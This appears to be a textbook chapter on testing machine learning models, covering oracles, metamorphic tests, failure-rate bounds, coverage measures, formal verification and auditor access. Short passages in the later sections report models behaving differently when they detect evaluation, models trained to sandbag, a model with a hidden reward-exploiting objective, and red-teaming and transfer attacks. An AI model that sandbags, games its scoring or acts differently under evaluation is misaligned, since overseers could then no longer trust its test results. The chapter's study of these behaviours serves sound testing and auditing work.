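A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to determine which output is correct. For the scorecard function, it is the table of points. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that many programs have no usable oracle. Some are written to compute an answer that nobody knows. Others produce so much output that nobody could check it all.

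When a machine learning model estimates probabilities on a noisy problem, a single outcome cannot show that an estimate was wrong. If the model gives a borrower a 55% chance of repaying and she repays, the estimate may have been too low, too high or exactly right. Testers therefore compare estimates with outcomes across groups. Of 1,000 borrowers with an estimated 90% chance of repaying, about 900 should repay, and a count below about 880 would suggest that the model overestimates their chances.

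Some cases have no outcome. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can find bad approvals in its records but not bad refusals. With a chatbot, people may disagree about which answer is best. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) lists subjective standards among the causes of the oracle problem, along with incomplete specifications and tasks too complex for a person to check.

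One remedy is to compare the program with a second one written independently, which testers call a *pseudo-oracle*. If their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but matching outputs can also be wrong. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from the same specification, using a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

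Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers. ISTQB warns that the two models may make similar errors, which is plausible because many models learn from much the same text. Having experts grade a sample of the same answers would show how often the grading model is wrong, except on questions the experts also get wrong.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

An oracle written as code can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model being tested changes the project's code, and a computer then runs tests based on the original programmers' fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software developers screened the problems for unfair tests.

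In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that the original programmer happened to choose but that doesn't appear in the bug report.

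The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test by reproducing the required name, even though a new, correct solution may fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, also found faulty tests.

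The 59.4% figure shouldn't be applied to the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and overly strict tests are one cause of failure. Tests lenient enough to accept wrong solutions would be more common among the problems that models usually passed, so an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

### A metamorphic test

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether two outputs relate as they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for either. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998. For example, the sine of 37 degrees must equal the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that gives different answers for the two is wrong about at least one of them.

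A tester can do the same with the two-unit loan network. Nobody knows a given borrower's true chance of repaying, but a loan officer might say that reducing her debts, with everything else unchanged, should never lower it. To test this relation, the tester runs the model on an application, reduces the debts, and runs it again:

| | Late payments | Debts | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 1 | 20% | 82% |
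| Changed application | 1 | 10% | 73% |

The network fails the test because its output fell. The tester found this without seeing any of the nine weights or knowing whether 82% or 73% is closer to the truth.

A different pair would have missed it, because reducing debts from 45% to 30% raises the output from 50% to 77%, as the loan officer expects. But a computer can generate thousands of pairs from old applications without data on which applicants repaid, so the method is useful for refused applicants, whose outcomes the lender will never learn.

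ISTQB gives a similar example, a model that predicts a person's age at death. Raising the number of cigarettes smoked should lower the predicted age. Other relations require the output to stay the same. For example, a slightly darker photograph of a dog should still get the label "dog".

A failed test shows a fault only if the relation itself is right. If borrowers with late payments and almost no debts do repay less often, perhaps because other lenders have already turned them down, then the network is correct and the loan officer is wrong. A model can also pass every such test and still be useless. For example, a model that gives every applicant a 50% chance never violates the rule about debts.

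### Accuracy and the 3/n rule

Measuring accuracy on held-out data is also black-box testing. The tester samples cases, uses the recorded outcomes as the oracle, and counts how often the model is right. If it is right in a share a of n independent cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

> margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

ISTQB gives the example of a model that must be 98% accurate, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. A tester who doesn't know the accuracy in advance must assume the worst case, a = 0.5, which requires n = 601 test cases. The model must get at least 589 of them right to reach 98%, and at that accuracy the margin of error is only about 1.1 points.

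Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model with a true accuracy of 97% would pass, with 589 or more right, about 9% of the time, while a model that is exactly 98% accurate would fail more than 40% of the time. A buyer who needs assurance of 98% accuracy should require the lower end of the margin to be above 98%, which takes a higher score or more cases.

Sometimes the question is how often a model does something unacceptable, such as missing a stop sign, and the model makes no such mistake in n tests. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the model fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

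> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Failure rate the tests should rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 |

The exact number for the first row is 299, which ISTQB gives for a safety requirement of "99% reliability with 95% confidence". A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. One failure in 3,000 tests is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 630, and a tester would need about 4,700 tests in total, with only that one failure, to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

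If a computer can run and grade one test per second, 3 million tests take about five weeks. If a person needs a minute to judge each output, judging all 3 million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Even a failure rate of 1 in a million may be too high for a model that millions of people use. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day would fail about 100 times a day.

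### What breaks the bound

The 3/n rule applies when the test cases are independent random draws from the cases the model will receive in use. The most obvious violation is a change in conditions between testing and use. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, describes a common mistake with early medical neural networks. Developers tested them on patients from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another, but the tests supported a claim only about the first hospital.

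Conditions also change over time. ISTQB distinguishes *data drift*, in which the inputs change, from *concept drift*, in which the correct output for the same input changes. A spam filter experiences data drift when criminals invent new kinds of phishing message. Testers can often detect data drift by comparing new inputs statistically with old ones, even if they don't know the correct outputs. This comparison may miss concept drift, because the inputs can look the same as before. For example, if a recession makes previously reliable borrowers likely to default, the lender may not find out until they do.

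The model can also change, because companies that sell access to language models update them periodically. ISTQB recommends treating an updated model as a new system and testing it again. A customer whose 3,000 tests of last month's version found no failures can't assume that the resulting bound on the failure rate holds for this month's version.

*Dependent cases* make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 X-rays, ten from each of 300 patients, and the model either reads all of a patient's X-rays correctly or misreads all of them. The hospital then has only 300 independent tests. If the model makes no errors, the result supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 independent tests would support. Near-identical photographs from the same camera have a similar effect.

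Reusing the test cases also weakens the result. If a developer finds five failures, fixes the model and repeats the same 3,000 tests until it passes them all, the final run shows little more than that the developer fixed those cases. The developer needs fresh test cases to establish a new bound.

The bound can also hide failures in rare groups. If 1% of patients have a particular condition, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. If the model fails on none of the 30, the upper bound on its failure rate for that group is about 3/30, or 10%. The model could fail on one in ten of these patients and still have an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. To get a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the group, the tester needs about 3,000 patients who have the condition.

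Some language models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models covertly misbehaved less often when they were aware of being evaluated.

Attackers look for inputs that make the model fail, so a failure rate of 1 in a million on random inputs gives little protection if they can find one that fails. They may not need the model's weights to do this. According to ISTQB, a tester can build a similar model with known internals, find altered inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the original. This often works because similar models tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

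*Red teaming* uses the same idea for defense. People or other models try to get harmful outputs from the model being tested, often over a conversation of 15 to 20 turns. This can uncover a failure that 3 million random questions would miss. But because the testers search for failures instead of sampling typical use, the share of successful attacks doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see a failure.

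### Pomerleau's driving network

In 1991, a change in conditions nearly caused a neural network to crash a Humvee. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught the network to steer. On each trip he drove for a few minutes while the network learned from camera images and his movements, and then he let it take over. This seemed to work until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau grabbed the wheel just in time.

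To find the cause, Pomerleau tested how the network responded to many different images. He found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the appearance of the bridge had confused it. By this account, he found the answer by changing inputs and watching outputs, although he described this part of his thesis as opening up the black box.

Such tests can reveal what a model relies on because the tester controls the input. On an ordinary drive, the road and the grass beside it point in the same direction, so a model that steers well could be following either. The tester can find out which by showing the model a picture in which they point in different directions. The metamorphic test of the loan network similarly changed only an applicant's debts.

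Pomerleau ran these tests after the network had failed, so he knew that something about the bridge mattered. More drives along grassy roads would not have revealed this. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 images from such drives without a failure would have supported a low failure rate on grassy roads, but they would have given no evidence about bridges.

### Is tested behavior enough for trust?

Some writers think that good test results are enough to justify using an opaque model. The philosopher Alex John London defended this view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. They rely on evidence that the drugs help patients. Plausible medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. London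 concludes that careful testing of a model's accuracy for its intended use should matter more than an explanation of how it works.

Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, made a more limited case in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019). She accepts opaque models when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, when they give the best results, or when they suggest ideas for people to investigate. Choosing which materials to try in a laboratory is a good example, because a bad suggestion wastes an experiment but the experiment reveals the mistake. A wrong sentencing decision does more serious harm, and carrying out the sentence doesn't reveal the mistake.

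Shen makes the strongest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. He argues that people trust a model *to do something*, which he calls a contract, and that this contract specifies the task, the kinds of input and what counts as success. Trusting the model means predicting that it will fulfill the contract. Anyone who can run the model on any input can gather evidence for that prediction directly, without knowing how the model works. Heart patients do something similar when they check their pulse after getting a pacemaker and gradually stop worrying.

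Shen argues that interpretability is not sufficient by drawing a comparison with software. A programmer can trust a very short program after reading it, but has to run a complicated one as well. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about bugs in a program he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". The argument seems right for large models, but the three-line arrest rule is short enough to check by reading. Shen allows for such cases and claims only that interpretability is not sufficient for many real problems.

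Shen's main argument is correct in principle, but to "run at will" a tester needs inputs like those in the contract and an oracle to judge whether the outputs are correct, and both are demanding requirements. Shen acknowledges that testers may lack suitable data before a model goes into use, and that building trust can take enormous effort. He admits that requirements such as acting ethically are hard to express in a form a computer can measure, though he thinks people should keep trying.

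The main objection to relying on tests is that they miss faults shared by the training and test data, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia study. More data of the same kind would have made the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion.

London and Shen can reply that this tested the wrong thing, since nobody had tested the model on patients at home. By London's standard, the model had not been validated for its intended use, and by Shen's, the test did not match the contract. That reply is fair, but testing the model directly would mean sending asthmatics home with pneumonia and counting the deaths, which no hospital should do.

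A metamorphic test would be safer. A tester could take patients without asthma, add asthma to their records, and check whether the predicted risk falls. This would expose the fault in an opaque neural network as easily as in a scorecard. But the tester has to think of asthma first, so the test doesn't help with patterns nobody suspects.

Partial dependence curves could help, because a computer can draw one for every feature from inputs and outputs alone, and a doctor can look through them for surprises. But they could miss faults that appear only in combinations of features. Fifty yes-or-no features form 1,225 pairs, which a computer can easily test, but more than 2 million groups of five. A person would still have to judge which effects make no medical sense.

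## Testing a model with its internals visible

A tester with access to a model's weights can do more than try inputs and look at the outputs. A computer can use the weights to calculate which change to an input would alter the output most, or to prove a statement about every possible input. Both methods work even if nobody understands what the weights mean.

### Coverage of ordinary code

White-box testing, in which testers use the internals to choose or judge tests, began with ordinary programs. The loan scorecard gives 2 points for no late payments, −1 for one and −3 for two or more. Suppose a programmer writes this five-line function for it:

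```python
def late_points(late):
    points = 1
    if late > 0:
        points = -1
    return points
```

*Statement coverage* is the share of lines that the tests run. A single test with one late payment runs all five lines and returns the right answer, −1. The second line is wrong, since a clean record should earn 2 points. The test does not reveal the mistake because the fourth line overwrites the wrong number.

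*Branch coverage* counts how many outcomes of each decision the tests reach. The condition "late > 0" can be true or false, so the first test covers only half of the branches. The tester covers the other half by adding a borrower with no late payments, for whom the function returns 1 instead of 2.

After the programmer corrects that line, both tests pass with full branch coverage, but the function is still wrong. It gives −1 to a borrower with two late payments, who should get −3. The programmer forgot this rule, and coverage can't show that a rule is missing because it measures only how much of the existing code the tests run. A black-box tester working from the points table would have found the omission.

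### Why code coverage says little about a network

The code for a plain feed-forward network can be just as short. In this version, the symbol @ multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers:

```python
def predict(x, layers):
    for weights, biases in layers:
        z = weights @ x + biases
        x = maximum(0, z)
    return x
```

A test with one applicant runs every line. The loop both repeats and ends, so branch coverage is also 100%. If the tester replaced all the weights with random numbers, coverage would stay at 100% even though the outputs would be worthless. The learned behavior is in the weights, which this code treats as data.

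In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as reading digits, steering cars and detecting malware. For each network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of its Python code.

### Testing the data and the training code

Ordinary methods work much better on the software that prepares the data and trains the model, because people wrote its rules. If the code handles missing incomes separately, branch coverage will show whether any test includes a missing income. A tester can also check that no patient appears in both the training and held-out data, or count the zeros in a column. In the pneumonia data, that count would have drawn attention to the misleading zeros for heart rate.

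Even gradient descent has parts with a clear test oracle. Suppose a model multiplies an input x by a weight w, and its error is (wx − y)², where y is the correct output. With w = 1, x = 2 and y = 5, the error is 9. According to calculus, it changes at a rate of

> 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 5) = −12

per unit of weight. A tester can check the program's answer by moving the weight slightly in both directions:

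> (error at w = 1.01 − error at w = 0.99) / 0.02 = (8.8804 − 9.1204) / 0.02 = −12

A program that left out the factor x would give −6 and fail the test. Accuracy alone might not expose this bug, because −6 has the right sign and training on this example would still reduce the error, but more slowly.

Data and training code can pass all these tests and still produce a bad model. For example, a model trained on the pneumonia records would have learned the asthma pattern even if the code had no bugs.

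### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed *neuron coverage* as a replacement for code coverage. (A neuron is another name for a unit.) A test activates a unit if the unit's output exceeds a chosen threshold t:

> neuron coverage = units that at least one test activates / all units

The ten inputs that ran all of the code activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the units, with each layer's outputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and t set at 0.75. Testing digit-reading networks on all 10,000 held-out images activated between 58% and 84% of their units, depending on the network.

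Their program, also called DeepXplore, looks for inputs that raise coverage and on which similar networks disagree. It starts with an input that all the networks classify alike, such as a photograph of a car, and picks one network at random. It then changes the photograph step by step to increase

> other networks' confidence in "car" − λ₁ × chosen network's confidence in "car" + λ₂ × output of a unit that no test has activated

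The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. Each step uses the same kind of calculation as gradient descent, but changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. The other networks serve as pseudo-oracles, so nobody has to label the new photographs. Limits on the allowed changes keep the images realistic. For instance, the program may only be allowed to brighten or darken the whole picture.

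One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. From 2,000 starting inputs, the program found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of the 15 networks. Like any pseudo-oracle, the method misses mistakes that all the networks share.

These results are good evidence for searching with gradients, but weaker evidence for neuron coverage. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the coverage term. Including it raised neuron coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The altered images were also further from the originals, which the researchers counted as greater diversity, but images can be further from the originals and still reveal the same fault.

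The two-unit loan network shows how tests with full neuron coverage can miss a fault. With a threshold of zero, an applicant with one late payment and debts of 45% activates unit A, and one with the same record and debts of 10% activates unit B. These two tests give 100% neuron coverage. Their outputs, 50% and 73%, fit the loan officer's rule that lower debts should never reduce the chance of repaying. Neither test reveals that the output falls when debts drop from 20% to 10%.

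### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption that raising neuron coverage improves a set of tests. They took existing methods for finding altered images that fool a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons, so they could compare tests with higher and lower coverage.

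In tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues, those with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects. The images in those tests were also less natural, and the networks' outputs on them leaned more toward particular classes. The researchers concluded that raising neuron coverage may not be a meaningful goal.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested why coverage-based tools seemed to work. Coverage measures divide a network's behavior into many small regions. Images that fool the network turn up throughout these regions, while natural images are sparse there. The tools may therefore have found faults because they searched for fooling images, and coverage may have contributed little. This fits the DeepXplore runs, in which the search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

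In another set of experiments, Yan and colleagues generated tests with a coverage-driven tool and then retrained models on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), higher coverage did not bring a corresponding improvement in the models. The tool was also less effective than a standard gradient-based attack that ignores coverage.

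Low coverage might still be a useful warning that tests have neglected part of a network, but a few inputs can be enough to reach high coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly 100% neuron coverage. The result depends heavily on the activation threshold, since fewer units count as activated when it is higher, and no specification determines what it should be.

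### Newer coverage measures

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. One divides each unit's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, surprise coverage, compares the activations a test produces with those from the training data. The analogy with ordinary code remains popular. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), for example, uses it to motivate coverage measures for networks.

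Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading newer measure that another team introduced in 2023. NLC does not require a threshold. For a single unit, it is the variance of the unit's outputs, and for a whole layer it also accounts for how the units' outputs vary together.

Their main objection is that adding tests can lower the score. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a unit, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two tests.

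Under the original proposal for NLC, the tester ignores any test that lowers the score, so the score depends on the order of the tests. If the pair with ±10 comes first, the tester ignores the other pair and the final score is 100. If the pair with ±5 comes first, the score rises from 0 to 25 and then to 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%.

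NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell which score would be enough. Kim and colleagues criticize using NLC to measure how complete a set of tests is, but they accept that it may still help programs generate varied tests.

### Proving a property for every input

*Verification* is a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a given region. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

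> y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. A tester could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a violation, but infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

*Interval bounds* cover all possible inputs at once. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. Each ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

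This proves that y is at most 2, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.5. The bound is too loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, when in fact they can't both be positive. Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this:

- If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ is larger, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

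These cases cover every pair of inputs, so y never exceeds 1. The inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1, so the maximum is 1.

Another way to tighten the bound is to keep track of the inputs with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which proves the same bound without splitting. Larger networks usually need both techniques. The verifier calculates bounds, and if they are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem and tries again on each part.

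Splitting can also give a complete answer about the loan network. Whether lower debts help depends only on which of its two units are on:

| Units that are on | Change in s for each extra tenth of income spent on debts |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | −0.8 |
| B only | +0.5 |
| Both | −0.3 |

The loan officer's rule fails only where B is on and A is off. A computer can work out from the weights that this happens only when debts are below 10% of income for borrowers with no late payments, below 20% for those with one, and below 10% for those with two. The metamorphic test found one pair of applications that broke the rule, but this calculation finds all of them, without anyone needing to know what A or B represents.

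### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a computer can't check them one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a method that avoids splitting most ReLUs into separate on and off cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, allows them to break the ReLU rule temporarily, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only if repeated repairs fail.

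They tried it on 45 networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks are a compact substitute for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as a strong left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

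One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when another aircraft is far away and much slower. It involves only five inputs and one output, so a verifier can check it without an account of how the network represents danger.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete. Their proof encodes logic puzzles as networks, much like the later proofs about how hard it is to explain a decision. All of these proofs concern only the worst case.

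The collision-avoidance networks have become much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition used 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples (inputs for which the stated property fails).

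### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The main part of the competition had 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. These are its results on five groups of networks:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
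| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region. Some of the VGG16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow small changes to every pixel. Designers remove cases that are too easy, so these percentages don't show how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary collection of images.

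Even VGG16 is tiny compared with current language models. Kimi K2, for example, is roughly 7,000 times larger.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. Ordinary training can produce a network that is more than 99% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. One network trained for easier verification labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the images, the verification program α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct when every color value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network with the same design was 57% accurate, and the program could prove that the label stays correct for only 35% of the images.

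Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs too. One, NeuralSAT, returned 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, returned no such answers, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8.

A wrong proof is harder to detect than a wrong counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth overall, claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, compared with 123 for the winner. The designers of those cases had removed most images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the competition can't establish this. The organizers want verifiers to eventually write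 out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down. For image classifiers, this is usually that small changes to a particular photograph don't alter the label, which doesn't show that the label is correct. A network that labeled every photograph "cat" would pass every such test, and the two vision transformers in the competition label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The oracle problem therefore affects proofs as well as tests. Nobody has a formula for "this photograph contains a pedestrian", so a verifier can't prove that a network recognizes pedestrians in general.

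Proofs about the sentence classifiers have another gap. These classifiers are meant to recognize, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence and found the smallest box containing their numbers. The verifiers' task was to check every point in the box. A proof doesn't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers.

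Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If an output is extremely close to a limit, a network may violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

For the pneumonia models, a verifier could check that adding asthma doesn't lower the predicted risk for any patient. This is a stronger check than a metamorphic test, which covers only a sample of patients, but someone would still have to think of testing the effect of asthma.

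### What auditors can do with more access

An auditor from outside the company often can't use any of these methods. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished several levels of access and argued that auditors need more than the ability to send questions:

| Access | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure accuracy, run metamorphic tests, try to provoke harmful outputs |
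| Partial, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some activations | Also see how close the model came to a different output |
| Full access to the weights | Also calculate gradients, switch off units, retrain the model and look for concepts inside it |
| Training data, documents and internal test results | Look for the causes of a problem and check the company's own tests |

The last row concerns a different kind of information, which a company could combine with any of the other three.

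Partial access can reveal a difference between models that the text alone doesn't show. Suppose two language models both refuse a dangerous request, but one assigns a probability of 0.1% to starting a helpful answer and the other assigns 40%. If the interface always returns the most likely response, the models look the same to someone who sees only the text, even though the second is much closer to complying.

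Full access reduces the computation needed for searches. An auditor who sees only outputs might estimate how each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph affects the result by changing them one at a time, which takes 3,072 extra queries for each step of the search. With the weights, the auditor can get all of these effects from one backward calculation, which takes about as much computation as a few queries.

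Retraining can uncover abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that one team had trained to underperform. Further training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored their performance. It also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so improvement alone didn't show which models had been.

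In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. This result supports giving auditors more access, but only one team was limited to queries, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having the weights from that of having the training data.

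Even full access to a model does not guarantee that an auditor can find a flaw that someone deliberately planted in it.

Companies worry that sharing weights could lead to theft. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own programs on a company's computers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. They call this *de facto* white-box access.

Auditors have often had much less access than that. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of background questions. METR got more information than an ordinary customer gets, but it had to rely on OpenAI's answers for facts it couldn't check.

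The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A neural network's source code without its weights could help an inspector check how the company prepared its data and trained the model, but the part that runs the model might show little more than the five-line loop above.
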